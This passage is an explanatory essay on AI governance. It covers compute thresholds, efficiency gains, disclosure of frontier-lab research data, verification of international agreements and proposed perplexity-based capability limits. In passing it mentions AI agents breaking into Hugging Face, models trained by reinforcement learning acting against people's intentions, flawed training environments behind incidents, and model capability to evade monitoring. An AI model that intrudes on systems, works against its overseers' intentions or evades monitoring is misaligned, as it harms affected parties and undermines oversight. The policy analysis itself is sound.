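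The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, although its developer can argue otherwise. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, for example because of algorithmic improvements. In California, a state department has to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only legislators can adopt them. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the EU's threshold and below both American thresholds.

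The 10²⁶ threshold dates from a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked. If efficiency has tripled every year, a model now needs about one-thirtieth of the compute it would have needed then. A developer using just under 10²⁶ operations today could match a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁷ in 2023.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish thinks this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. He also argues that regulators should consider what a model can do and how much AI speeds up research. In his view, a 10²⁶ threshold alone left the July 2026 break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face outside regulation.

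A tenfold cut would restore the threshold's original reach only temporarily. It would make up for about two years of erosion if progress is threefold a year, or one year if progress is tenfold. A law could instead lower the threshold automatically each year, but legislators would have to choose a rate. If they assumed threefold progress and the true rate was tenfold, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. If they assumed tenfold and the true rate was threefold, it would be 37 times too low and would burden many developers of harmless models. The revenue tests in the American laws protect small companies from that burden, but they also exempt small companies that build dangerous models.

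### What governments can learn from published research

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. They argued that traditional regulation struggles to keep up with AI, and that regular measurement could reveal important new capabilities or harms early. Publications are one source of data for such monitoring. CSET, for example, uses them to forecast which research clusters will grow.

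Publications now reveal much less about the most capable models. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code open source for only 4. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the parameter count, training data size and training time of several of their largest models.

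Outsiders can still estimate training compute. Epoch AI multiplies the hardware's speed by the time it ran, or counts the operations that a given architecture and dataset require. When it lacks the information for either method, it can infer compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This last method is risky for regulators because it assumes that the developer is about as efficient as others. If a company needs 3 × 10²⁵ operations for a score that usually takes 3 × 10²⁶, the estimate will be ten times too high and will hide the company's gain in efficiency. McCandlish says that outsiders have generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude.

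Public research remains a good guide to what many people will soon be able to do. For example, Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups still publish on distributed training, which spreads one training run across several sites. If these methods improve, someone could train a large model on many small clusters that no inspector visits. A government that follows this research can learn how fast the connections between sites must be and adjust its rules on small clusters before the methods spread.

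Monitoring researchers may also help detect secret programmes. Barnett argues that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would have trouble recruiting the best of them for such a programme without anyone noticing. But when a researcher stops publishing, that is weak evidence of secret recruitment, since many do so when they join a company.

### The data that economists want

Regulators would learn more about the pace of progress from research inputs than from publications. Cunningham and colleagues list data that they think companies could measure and share publicly.

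| Data for companies to publish | What outsiders know now |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training | very little |
| Research staff by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year |
| Spending on experiment compute, by subject and over time | rough shares for a few companies |
| Spending on running AI models that do research | nothing |
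| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | estimates for several companies, but no trend |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | surveys and benchmark results |

The price index is necessary because chips get cheaper while salaries don't. A company that doubles its spending could be buying far more than twice as much computing.

The largest gap in the data is spending on AI that does research, and even a single percentage would be informative. Cunningham and colleagues model AI labour as K × Cᵞ, where K is the compute that runs the AI researchers, C is their capability and γ sets how much capability is worth compared with quantity. They put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, with C scaled so that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies it by e. One extra point is then as useful as running 16% to 35% more AI researchers.

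If a company divides its budget well, one extra point raises its total research effort by about γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI. The central estimate is that self-sustaining acceleration would require an increase of about 15% per point. S would then have to be about half if γ is 0.3, and nearly the whole budget if γ is 0.15. These figures are rough, because the range for γ comes from old data and combines two studies of different tasks. But a company that reported S rising from 5% to 40% would give governments a much clearer warning than any count of papers.

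Anthropic has begun to publish some of this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access that its own risk assessment teams have.

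The main argument against disclosure is that it helps competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges this when explaining why OpenAI decided to publish some of its own measurements, and McCandlish does the same for Anthropic's compute. Besides the risk to profits, if information about one company's methods lets others train more efficiently, disclosure speeds up the progress that regulators are trying to monitor and further erodes compute thresholds.

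Totals and shares reveal much less than methods do, but they can still be informative. Rivals who see a low compute figure next to a high benchmark score can infer that a more efficient approach exists, which may encourage them to look for it.

Confidential access avoids much of this problem but leaves the public unable to check the conclusions. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

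Regulators with complete data might still disagree about how fast research is accelerating. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

### Is time running out to restrain AI?

Barnett argues that algorithmic progress shortens the time in which governments could still restrain advanced AI if they wanted to.

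1. Governments may one day conclude that further AI development is too dangerous.
2. Restricting training is much easier than restricting use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a small cluster.
3. Restricting training works only while dangerous models require clusters large enough to find and monitor. Efficiency gains steadily reduce the size needed.
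4. Discoveries are almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method. Governments should therefore prepare before they know whether they will need to.

The third step allows a rough calculation. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations today and that a hidden cluster can perform 10²³ without detection. If progress cuts the operations required to a third each year, the hidden cluster would be sufficient in 8.4 years. If it cuts them to a tenth, the wait would be four years. If hidden clusters also become 1.49 times as powerful each year, matching recent growth in chip performance per dollar, the times fall to about 6.2 and 3.4 years. Nobody knows the real starting values, and Barnett concedes that there is no clear point of no return.

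One objection is that the restrictions themselves would probably slow progress. If the most important gains depend on growing compute, a cap on training runs would deprive researchers of the large experiments they use to find and test new methods. An enforced threshold would then erode more slowly than today's rate of progress suggests. This objection is weaker if AI can do research well using small experiments. Barnett expects that restraint lasting more than a few months would also require some limits on research.

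Another objection is that governments' ability to monitor AI can also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries could check each other's compliance. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Data centres could keep a register of their work, and inspectors could rerun some of it elsewhere to check what the chips are doing. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group could still run models that answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run.

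Most of these methods need years of development, but one promising type, a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, might take less than two years to design and test. It could then be added to existing chips. Some forms of restraint may therefore become easier at first and harder only later.

However, algorithmic progress requires stricter verification. Under the register system, a data centre has to show that it has too little unexplained computing time for a forbidden run. If the computation needed for a forbidden run falls from 10²⁶ to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, the limit on unexplained time has to fall 27-fold too. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the main difficulties for this reason.

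The disclosure about Claude makes the argument more urgent for some proposals. backslashN describes a plan for an international agreement that would let researchers publish algorithmic advances, assuming governments monitored every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models already need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, unmonitored clusters may be able to exploit these advances sooner than the plan assumed.

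Critics can also question whether the preparations have as few drawbacks as Barnett suggests. Chip registers and incident reports cost relatively little, and governments could abandon them later. Limiting sales of chips to small buyers, which Barnett also recommends, would strengthen the few companies that rent out computing power. Tracking and interviewing researchers, a possible way to enforce later limits on research, would be much more intrusive. Uncertainty about timing is a good reason to take the inexpensive, reversible steps early, but a weaker reason to take steps that concentrate the market or intrude on researchers.

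### Limits based on what a model can do

If compute is an increasingly poor guide to capability, regulators could set limits on capability instead. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposed that companies use how well their models predict text to compare them and to inform shared safety standards. Developers would adopt common limits and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI to an agreed level.

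Perplexity is another way to express the loss. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i of a text with N tokens, then

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4. Lower values are better.

A limit on perplexity would account for more efficient pretraining, unlike a compute threshold. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) considers it much better than compute alone. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become too easy.

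Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but gave three reasons why loss is a poor basis for a limit. 凤凰网 summarises these reasons in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had roughly the same loss, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked the more capable o3. If a point on Anthropic's measure is about equal to one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is equivalent to roughly 30 times more compute.

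Kaplan's second reason is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse without making the final model weaker.

The third is that the limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and scoring rules that models train on), and it says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds that companies could also improve their methods while staying below the limit, then advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

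Different companies' losses are not directly comparable. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units. Suppose one model splits a text into a million tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another splits the same text into 800,000 tokens with an average loss of 2.5. Their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2, but both models predict the whole text equally well, because the total loss is 2 million in each case. Measuring loss per character on a shared, secret text would fix this problem, but a developer could still train on similar text to do better, or deliberately do worse.

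A more basic difficulty is deciding where to set the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, also quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Without such a prediction, a limit can slow companies down but can't reliably stop them before they reach a particular dangerous capability.

Most of these objections apply only if loss is the sole measure, and Pachocki proposed using it alongside others. Kaplan wants companies to track three more measures: the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would fit with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait for a period after training a new frontier model before using it to develop stronger AI.

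The measures also differ in when regulators can use them. A developer can calculate a training run's compute beforehand and forecast the loss fairly well, but it can test the finished model's capability only after training. By then a limit may be too late because, as Barnett points out, a company cannot reliably prove to others that it has deleted every copy. For the most serious risks, regulators would therefore still need a compute threshold to decide which training runs to examine in advance, even if they use capability tests to decide what happens afterwards.
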